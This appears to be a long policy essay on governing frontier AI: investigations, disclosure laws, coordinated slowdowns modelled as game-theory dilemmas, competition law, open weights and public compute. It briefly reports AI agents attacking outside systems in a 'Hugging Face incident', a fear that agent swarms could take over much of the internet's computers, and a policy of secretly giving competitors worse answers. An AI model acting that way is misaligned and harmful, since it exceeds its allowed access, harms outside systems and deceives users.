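The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

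Investigative powers complement disclosure laws. When a company publishes a framework or risk assessment, investigators can compare its specific claims with its internal records. They can also subpoena documents that the company would never show an evaluator it had invited. But an investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong, and the agency may keep its findings confidential, so planners get little warning.

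The FTC has also questioned the state laws that produce such disclosures. In July it sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Whether disclosure works without a power to stop

One fair criticism of disclosure duties is that a developer could publish an alarming report and release the model anyway. Publicity does sometimes change decisions. Anthropic dropped its policy of secretly giving worse answers to suspected competitors after researchers criticised it. But the company could reverse that policy. When criticism begins on release day, a developer can't recall open weights or undo attackers' discovery of flaws.

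The quality of the assessments is also a problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks and notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Outsiders can check whether a company followed its own method, but showing that the method was good enough is much harder. Illinois's audits will have the same limitation if they test only compliance.

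### Dependence on the company for access

An evaluator who works inside a company by invitation may worry that a harsh report will end the arrangement. Shared funding would help, but evaluators would still depend on the company's staff to explain its systems. Many qualified people have also worked for a frontier developer or hope to. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a waiting period before anyone moves between jobs at evaluators and developers, along with a public record of every limit on evaluators' access.

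The law can also create sources of information that don't depend on a developer's invitation. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. These protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

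### Capable models below the thresholds

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched with 10²⁶ in two years. After that, a developer could build its equal without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53. Distillation could bring that date forward, because the law's definition doesn't mention the computing used to train the model being copied.

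Because of the revenue threshold, a start-up with billions from investors but no products could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ calculations and still not count as a large frontier developer. Its release report would need only basic facts, such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and not a risk assessment. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. If the definition also covered companies that spend heavily on training, whatever their revenue, it would include such a start-up and still exempt small firms.

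### Keeping sensitive findings secret

A detailed report on what a model can attack could help attackers, and a list of who can approve a release shows outsiders whom to pressure. Both state laws therefore let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A company that redacts a document must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

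Planners rarely need the sensitive details about a new model. A hospital can call in extra staff if it knows that a model much better at hacking will probably reach the public within two months. It doesn't need to know which flaws the model found. Such a notice would also alert attackers and competitors, but it wouldn't give them access to the model. The draft about Mythos that leaked in March revealed roughly this much, 12 days before the restricted release.

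## Agreements to slow or space out releases

A developer that wants to delay its next release has to consider that its rivals may not. AI researchers and executives have therefore proposed that the leading developers slow down together. In September 2026 the heads of the largest developers publicly endorsed the idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models within the next ten weeks.

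### Slower research, spaced releases and conditional pauses

An agreement to "slow down" can mean three things. Developers could slow the research that makes models more capable. They could continue the research but release models later or less often. Or they could agree to stop work if something specific happens, such as a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities.

These agreements differ in how they affect the private frontier, the best capability inside any developer. Suppose the private frontier rises by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and developers release each model two months after finishing it. If we ignore the intervals between releases, the public frontier trails the private frontier by 2.5 points.

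| Agreement | Private frontier's gain in a year | Gap between private and public |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 2.5 points |
| Research slows by a third | 10 points | 1.7 points |
| Releases wait three months longer | 15 points | 6.25 points |
| Research stops for three months | 11.25 points | Falls to 0 during the pause, then returns to 2.5 |

Releasing models later leaves the private frontier unchanged and more than doubles the gap between it and the models the public can use. Firms' staff would also have sole use of the better models for longer, which could speed up their research. Of the three kinds of agreement, only slower research holds back the private frontier from the start, since a conditional pause has no effect on it until somebody triggers the pause.

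*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by when developers build models above a given capability, not by when they release them. *America First*, a newsletter article, says that slowing only public releases has some appeal because American companies could then keep their lead, but notes that this is speculation.

If firms released models less often, each release would bring a larger jump in capability. An agreement meant to help defenders should instead set a minimum wait before public release, during which defenders could use the new model to repair their systems.

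### Why firms say they cannot slow alone

Anthropic gave its reason in a June essay on AI systems that build their successors, writing that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation. Two tables show how much the outcome depends on what a company gains by racing alone. The numbers rank outcomes for each firm, with firm A's result first.

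| Racing alone pays 4 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when each could have had 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

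| Racing alone pays 2 | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by making the same choice as B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back gives A 3p on average and racing gives 1 + p, so A should hold back when p is above one half. In this game, called a stag hunt, two firms that distrust each other can still end up racing.

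Commentators use both descriptions. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) uses the first in its title. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes a definition that also fits the first game, in which each party believes it gains by defecting. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead, however, attributes the letter's failure to a lack of confidence that others would follow, which would be a sufficient explanation only in the second game.

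### Telling the two games apart

The most direct evidence would come from observing what a firm does when it knows its rivals have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it keeps racing, while in a stag hunt it stops too. Nobody has run that test. OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks in the summer, but the pause was too short and partial to show how rivals would respond to a longer, full one. It does show that a leading firm can pause briefly on its own without losing its lead, since OpenAI still topped the general index in September.

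Public offers to slow down are weaker evidence of which game a firm is in. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A firm in the second game would make this offer sincerely, but a firm in the first could make it too, because the offer requires nothing of the firm until somebody accepts it.

Internal estimates of what a lead is worth would be more informative. Leads on the general index have typically lasted about seven weeks, which suggests that a company gains little by racing while others hold back. If AI-assisted research made a lead grow by itself, the lead would be worth far more. An executive who thinks the next model could cause a catastrophe should see less value in their company being the only one to build it, so people disagree about which game applies partly because they disagree about risk.

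An agreement may also suit some firms better than others. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. An agreement that kept the firms in their current order would suit Anthropic better than a developer that is still behind, such as xAI.

### What verification changes

In the second game, inspection can be enough by itself. Once A is sufficiently sure that B has stopped, A wants to stop.

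In the first game, A races even when it is certain that B has stopped, so inspection must be backed by a penalty for cheating. If inspectors catch a racing firm with probability d and the penalty is F, restraint is the better choice when d × F exceeds 1. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be above 2.

Rivals can also punish a breach by going back to racing. Suppose the first game repeats, with probability δ that each round is followed by another. If the others discover a breach after one round, a firm no longer gains by cheating once δ is at least one third. If discovery takes two rounds, δ has to be at least 0.58. Quick detection therefore makes a fragile agreement more stable, unless one round of cheating is enough to win a permanent lead.

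Agreements that cover only releases are the easiest to check, because releases are public and research happens inside the company, but they also do the least. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes three ways to slow development itself: limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a developer must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress it may make at a time. Leicht thinks a lasting system would combine all three. Input limits are popular because they are simple to measure, but he considers them fairly easy to game. The same chips can serve customers or run experiments, so an inspector would need to know how they are being used as well as how many there are. Embedded evaluators could help with that.

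An agreement also needs rules for when a pause starts and ends. In its essay, Anthropic asks for a stated trigger, a condition for resuming, and someone to adjudicate. It also asks for several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same terms.

### What the companies promised in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 4 June, it was calling for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, which would depend on other developers taking part, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported.

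On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The statement also says that society may need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026).

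A copy of the signatory list made that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signers, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi).

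The signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not promise to do so. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the request as help with tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. That modest aim probably helps explain why so many senior people could sign.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been sharply speeding up AI development since about the summer, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computers. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to learn much from, but that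 an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

Under Amodei's plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, so even the full plan is milder than the pause Anthropic had discussed in June.

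The other leaders replied at once:

| | Response | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Right direction, details still to settle | None |

*Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026) quotes Altman's reply, and Rosenbacke and colleagues record the others. OpenAI had already been debating the question. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that days earlier its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. President Trump was less receptive, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic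 boss urges AI slowdown*.

Anthropic and OpenAI did bring in the evaluators, and six companies, including Google and SpaceX, signed the White House accord on internal controls and audits, but none of them announced a limit on the rate of progress. Google released Gemini 4 Argon 18 days after Amodei's essay. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the general index in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed eight days later. These releases are weak evidence of the speed of current research, because the companies may have trained the models before September. But outsiders have seen no sign of a slowdown.

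On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement did not commit its signers to any action, but it came shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which put the complaint in front of investors.

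The criticism of the February decision is fair. A company that believes a pause alone is useless can reasonably decline to promise one, but then it should not have promised one in 2023, when the same argument applied.

### Why a few firms could agree more easily

Trust is easier to establish among three developers than among ten. Suppose, in the second game, that a firm benefits from restraint only if every other firm also holds back, and that the firms decide independently. Each of three firms would have to be about 71% confident that each of the other two will hold back, and with ten firms the required confidence in each of the other nine rises to about 93%. Mutual inspections would also involve only three pairs of firms instead of 45.

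The firms just behind the frontier limit how long an agreement to slow releases could last. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about 8 index points, or four months. If the leaders stopped completely and the followers kept their pace, the followers would catch up in four months. If the leaders halved their speed, catching up would take eight months.

Followers might slow down too, since they learn from the leaders. Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the US would leave Chinese developers with weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. That would extend the agreement, but nobody knows by how much.

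### Investors

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that investors have bet on speed. Anthropic's contract payments for the coming year slightly exceed a year's revenue at its recent rate, and a company in that position can't easily justify to shareholders letting a rival sell the better model.

A joint slowdown would be easier for firms to accept because customers would have no better model to switch to, and the firms could move chips from research to paying users. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might do this, according to Leicht, who adds that cynics could say it would suit Meta because the company is better at selling products than at making breakthroughs. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, so the savings could be large.

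That also makes a joint slowdown look like a cartel. The firms could benefit partly by spending less on improving their products, at their customers' expense.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output.

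Even if a court weighed the benefits of an agreement, it might not accept safety as a defence. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. AI companies could respond that their products mostly endanger people who never bought them, but they would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that argument.

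The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, but there is also little assurance that anyone will stop. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal agreement among the companies is riskiest. Felstead observes that the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists.

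On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint claims harm to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). It relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

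The complaint treats these remarks as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They are weaker evidence that any of the companies slowed down, and the stronger models released since make the claimed harm harder to show. But the suit could discourage executives from discussing an agreement openly, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge a genuine one.

The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of firms that wanted both regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also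 reject an exemption and propose structured safety talks in the meantime.

Narrower options exist. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a limited exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time of the consumers' suit. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on security risks. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, says he thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

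Sharing test results about dangerous capabilities could fit within these narrower options much more easily than agreeing on release dates or research speed. A law requiring every developer to wait would be a legally safer way to slow releases or research, because firms that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It would also take the decision away from the firms that profit from it.

### China

Amodei's second step covers only democracies, and fear of losing the lead to China limits how far it could go. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. But training runs are harder to count than missiles, and a copied file of model weights is easier to hide than either.

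In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the fear of China catching up during a slowdown is exaggerated. By his account, the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, which matters more than a few months' lead in research because more compute can run more AI researchers and experiments. He also considers the objection that China could pool its chips while American companies could not. If five American developers split the US compute evenly, each would have less than twice the compute of a single Chinese programme using the pooled chips. Export controls could also fail during a slowdown.

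Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. This position leaves room for a slowdown but gives the company a ready reason to end one early. American firms could probably slow down modestly without losing their lead while their compute advantage over China lasts, but a long pause would probably put that lead at risk unless China joined it.

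### The lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

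Four of the five companies face two lawsuits, one from consumers who say the companies agreed to slow down and another from nonprofits who say the law requires them to stop. Warnings about the technology from the companies' executives are evidence in both cases.

An injunction would solve the problem shown in the payoff tables, since it would bind all five firms and penalise any that raced. It should also carry little risk under competition law, for the same reason as a statute. But a judge would have to decide which research counts as developing the most advanced models, and then supervise that research inside five companies. The order would not reach DeepSeek or Moonshot, so the halt would start to lose its effect within months.

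## Proposals to spread frontier development more widely

Government reviews, disclosure duties and joint slowdowns leave frontier development with the firms that already do it. Governments could instead try to increase the number of organisations that can build or hold the best models. They could stop large firms from absorbing challengers, pay for computing power that outsiders can use, encourage developers to publish weights, or train models themselves. Only a proposal that adds a developer at the frontier would make capability jumps smaller, since a developer several months behind releases models weaker than those already on sale.

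### Competition enforcement

Competition authorities can block a merger, forbid particular contract terms or make a dominant firm share what it owns. Corrigan wants American policy to promote more competition among suppliers of computing power, fairer conditions for firms that build models and applications, and open channels for reaching customers.

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Blocking the purchase would keep the site independent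 of the largest chipmaker, but it wouldn't create another frontier developer.

A company can also get much of what a takeover offers without buying the other company. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired its founder and other executives, in a deal worth $20 billion. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that companies must report a merger to regulators, who can block it, but a licence followed by some hiring looks like two ordinary business decisions. The Justice Department would have to show that the arrangement worked as a merger, even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. It could seek fines but probably won't undo the deal.

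The outcome matters for model developers too, because Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI took the same form. The Chinese journalist 许 reports in *规避反垄断审查?* that the chair of the Federal Trade Commission said in January that his agency had begun checking whether companies design such deals to avoid review. The deals left some start-ups almost empty, while others, including Groq, kept growing. Regulators could require companies to report any licensing deal in which they also hire most of a start-up's senior staff. But founders and investors would then lose an easy way to sell, which could make them less willing to fund new developers.

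Partnerships with cloud companies pose a similar dilemma. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, partly in computing credits. According to Corrigan, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and got an exclusive licence to use its models. It was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment, and 49% after that. An authority could forbid exclusive terms like these. But OpenAI needed the money to keep running, so a strict ban in 2023 might have removed a frontier developer. The exclusivity has since loosened, and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra through two outside cloud services.

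The FTC (2025) published a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers, but the report doesn't change any contract. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for Microsoft's conduct. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reported in June that responses to the investigation had raised AI as well as the cost of Microsoft's software.

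The most ambitious remedy is compulsory licensing. A 1956 settlement required AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents royalty-free. Corrigan cites research that found a 15% rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. An authority could similarly order a frontier developer to license its training methods, which would help rivals that already had enough chips. Licensing the weights of a model like Claude Mythos would help far more firms, but would also give each of them a powerful hacking tool. The authority would have to decide which firms could keep the weights secure, and would in effect be running its own restricted release.

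All of these remedies are slow. The Justice Department's wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden, so it is at least 21 months old. The typical leader on the general index, by comparison, has stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Competition enforcement might influence who is at the frontier in 2030, but it can't do much about the next few releases.

### Public compute and a research commons

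Konwinski objects to private companies controlling access to the frontier and proposes a research commons that would bring together university and industry researchers. It would need frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, support staff, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He writes that universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI but now have essentially no access to state-of-the-art systems. Participants at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved in 2026 to build such a commons.

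Existing public machines are much smaller than that. Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for researchers, opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. If each counts as one H100, the machine has about 0.3% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of that year. California's SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which is still only a plan. A consortium is due to propose a design by 1 January 2027 if the legislature funds the work.

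A government could afford a larger site than Isambard-AI. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $4 billion, assuming Epoch AI's estimate of construction costs and OpenAI's ratio of power to computing. It would have 18 times the computing capacity of Isambard-AI but only 6% of what OpenAI had in December 2025, and many research groups would share it.

Konwinski accepts that a commons can't match the largest private budgets. He hopes scarcity will push its researchers towards new model designs and safety techniques that the leading firms overlook. DeepSeek offers some precedent, since Corrigan attributes its efficient methods partly to American limits on its chip supply. But openly publishing a much cheaper way to train models would let many developers advance at once, which could itself produce a capability jump. It would also make laws based on training compute less useful.

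The stronger reason to fund a commons is that researchers who don't work for frontier developers could repeat the developers' safety tests, look for weaknesses that several companies' models share, and publish what they find. This takes far less compute than training a rival model, but it requires the companies to give researchers proper access.

### Publishing model weights

Publishing weights is the fastest way to spread a capability. In its December report on Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks, open collaboration and safety research among the benefits of open weights. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company.

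However, most people who download a model cannot build the next one. Longpre and colleagues found a growing layer of groups that compress or adapt other developers' models for easier use. These groups spread the supply of AI but still depend on whoever trains the original models. DeepSeek alone accounted for 9.6% of recent downloads, and the researchers see a possible new concentration around it and Alibaba's Qwen. Developers also often publish weights without disclosing the training data. Models with disclosed training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

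The main drawback is that a developer has to judge the danger correctly the first time. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. OpenAI published the weights despite concluding that doing so could add to what people can do in biology.

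Developers often justify releasing an open model by arguing that it has low marginal risk, meaning it adds little danger beyond what is already available. This is reasonable for a single release, since a second open model with the same abilities adds little to the danger from the first. But it lets the least cautious developer set the standard for the others. After Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American company could argue, probably correctly, that releasing an equally capable open model would make almost no difference.

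Governments therefore have the most influence over the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous capability. They could require its developer to delay release while software maintainers use the model to find and repair flaws. Z.ai chose to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is too short for most repairs. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States recognise limits on open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

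### Models built by governments

A public project could train a model without needing to sell it. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters. They published the weights along with the training data and methods, so outsiders can study it far more thoroughly than most open-weight models. Apertus was well behind the frontier when it was released.

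Switzerland has shown that a small country can keep the skills needed to train a language model. Those skills help a government judge companies' claims and hire people who understand them. But a public developer would need billions of dollars a year and access to scarce chips to supply a new frontier capability. It would also make its own release decisions, and a government might keep a strong hacking model for its intelligence services instead of giving it to hospitals and software maintainers.

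### How many developers would be safest

More developers at the frontier would make the capability jumps between public models smaller and give customers an alternative when one supplier fails. An organisation that Anthropic refused access to Mythos could apply to another company. If the new developers trained their models differently, an attack that worked on one would be less likely to work on all of them. Corrigan adds that a varied industry is harder to surprise, citing the three complacent American car firms that lost ground for decades after Japanese carmakers introduced smaller, more efficient cars in the 1970s.

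However, every additional developer is another company that thieves could steal weights from, or that might publish them carelessly. New developers may also have less money for security. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Racing could also get worse, because an agreement to slow down requires more trust among ten firms than among three.

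A rough calculation shows how these effects change with the number of developers. Suppose the private frontier rises by 15 index points a year and equally good developers each release a model every six months, with the releases evenly spaced. Suppose also that each developer has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable in a given month and a 10% chance each year of losing or publishing the weights of a dangerous model (both percentages are invented).

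| Frontier developers | Average step | All unavailable in a given month | At least one dangerous set of weights escapes in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 0.01% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.75 points | Almost 0% | 65% |

Going from one developer to three removes most of the step and nearly all the risk of a complete outage. But going from three to ten makes the steps only 1.75 points smaller and adds 38 percentage points to the chance of an escape. Real outages are less independent than this calculation assumes. In June, for example, the American government restricted two companies' models at once. That strengthens the case for having the third or fourth developer in another country, but not for having dozens of developers.

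The result depends heavily on the 10% risk of an escape at each developer. If good security and cautious management cut that to 1%, ten developers would have about the same combined risk as one careless developer has in the table. Governments that want more developers should therefore pay for security as well as chips.

### Whether supervision needs a small number of developers

Belfield argues that frontier AI is suited to detailed regulation because so few companies can develop it. In 2024, he expected that international rules would need to cover only five to ten of them. Each sensitive good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He would start with advance notice of large training runs and build up to risk assessments, data centre audits and official approval before release. Companies that refused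 would not be allowed to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

Detailed testing requires scarce experts. An agency with 60 of them could assign 20 to each of three developers or six to each of ten. Anthropic has admitted six METR staff to its offices, so covering ten developers would still be manageable, but covering a hundred would not. Simpler duties, such as reporting incidents, can cover many more companies at little extra cost.

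The number of releases also matters. Belfield expected each company to do only one or two frontier training runs a year. But Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, though some may have been updates without a new pre-training run.

Having few developers also makes some parts of supervision harder. The regulator depends on the firms for information and has few other firms to compare them with. It may hesitate to suspend a model that a third of the market relies on. If the regulator controls who can buy chips, it can also keep the number of developers low to make its own work easier, while competition authorities are trying to increase that number.

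Belfield acknowledges that his plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, let developers do without huge data centres. It would also do little about a capable developer in a country that hasn't joined.

### When an open-weight model reached the Mythos level

Kimi K3.1 Pro complicates the arguments both for and against spreading frontier development. Martin reports that in AISI's tests, Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. The networks had no human defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

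Supporters of wider access got much of what they wanted when Moonshot published the weights in November. A European bank that Anthropic had left out could now run a comparable model on its own machines. It no longer needed a company's approval, and an order like the one in June could not cut off its access.

But attackers got the same model on the same day. Equal access helps them more at first, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find and repair many. Running a large model also takes hardware and skilled staff, which a criminal group may have and a small water company may not. Open release didn't make the capability jump smaller either. GLM-5.3 had been clearly weaker than Mythos 5 at building attacks, and about ten weeks later anyone could download a model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

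A company keeps more control over a model after release if people can't download it. Martin reports that in December, Anthropic announced a ban on any customer using Claude to break encryption. The National Security Agency had reportedly urged AI companies to limit this kind of research. Moonshot can add a rule like that to its own service, but not to copies that people have already downloaded.

Kimi's weights also came out at a busy time for defenders. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, nicknamed "Black October", as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. These disclosures came before the weights were released, so they provide no evidence about Kimi's effects.

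Supervising American developers could not have prevented this release, since Moonshot is in Beijing, but it did give selected defenders several months with Mythos before attackers had an equivalent. More open development would have given every defender a tool sooner, but shortened or removed that head start. On balance, the case favours briefly restricting a new hacking capability while giving many more defenders access. It supports a long restriction much less, because somebody else will probably publish an equivalent.

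The same thing is likely to happen again soon. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have completed AISI's hardest simulated network, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

### Merging the leaders into one public project

Belfield's final proposal would concentrate development further. The United States and its allies would form a public-private partnership and jointly carry out frontier training runs at sites with extensive security. They would agree on a pilot project, expand it if it worked, bring in the remaining private projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that the partnership could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by technology companies or by one country, but he expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades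 to build.

A merger would solve some problems that supervision can't. American developers would no longer race one another, and they could slow down without an agreement that looks like a cartel. Security staff would have fewer sites to protect. Elected governments would have a direct say in which defenders got a new model first, and the project could announce its release dates well in advance.

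The most obvious objection, based on the table, is that having one developer instead of three would make each step three times as large if the pace of research and the release schedule stayed the same. The project could release intermediate models more often, but no competitor would force it to. A single theft could also expose the combined research of every leading American company.

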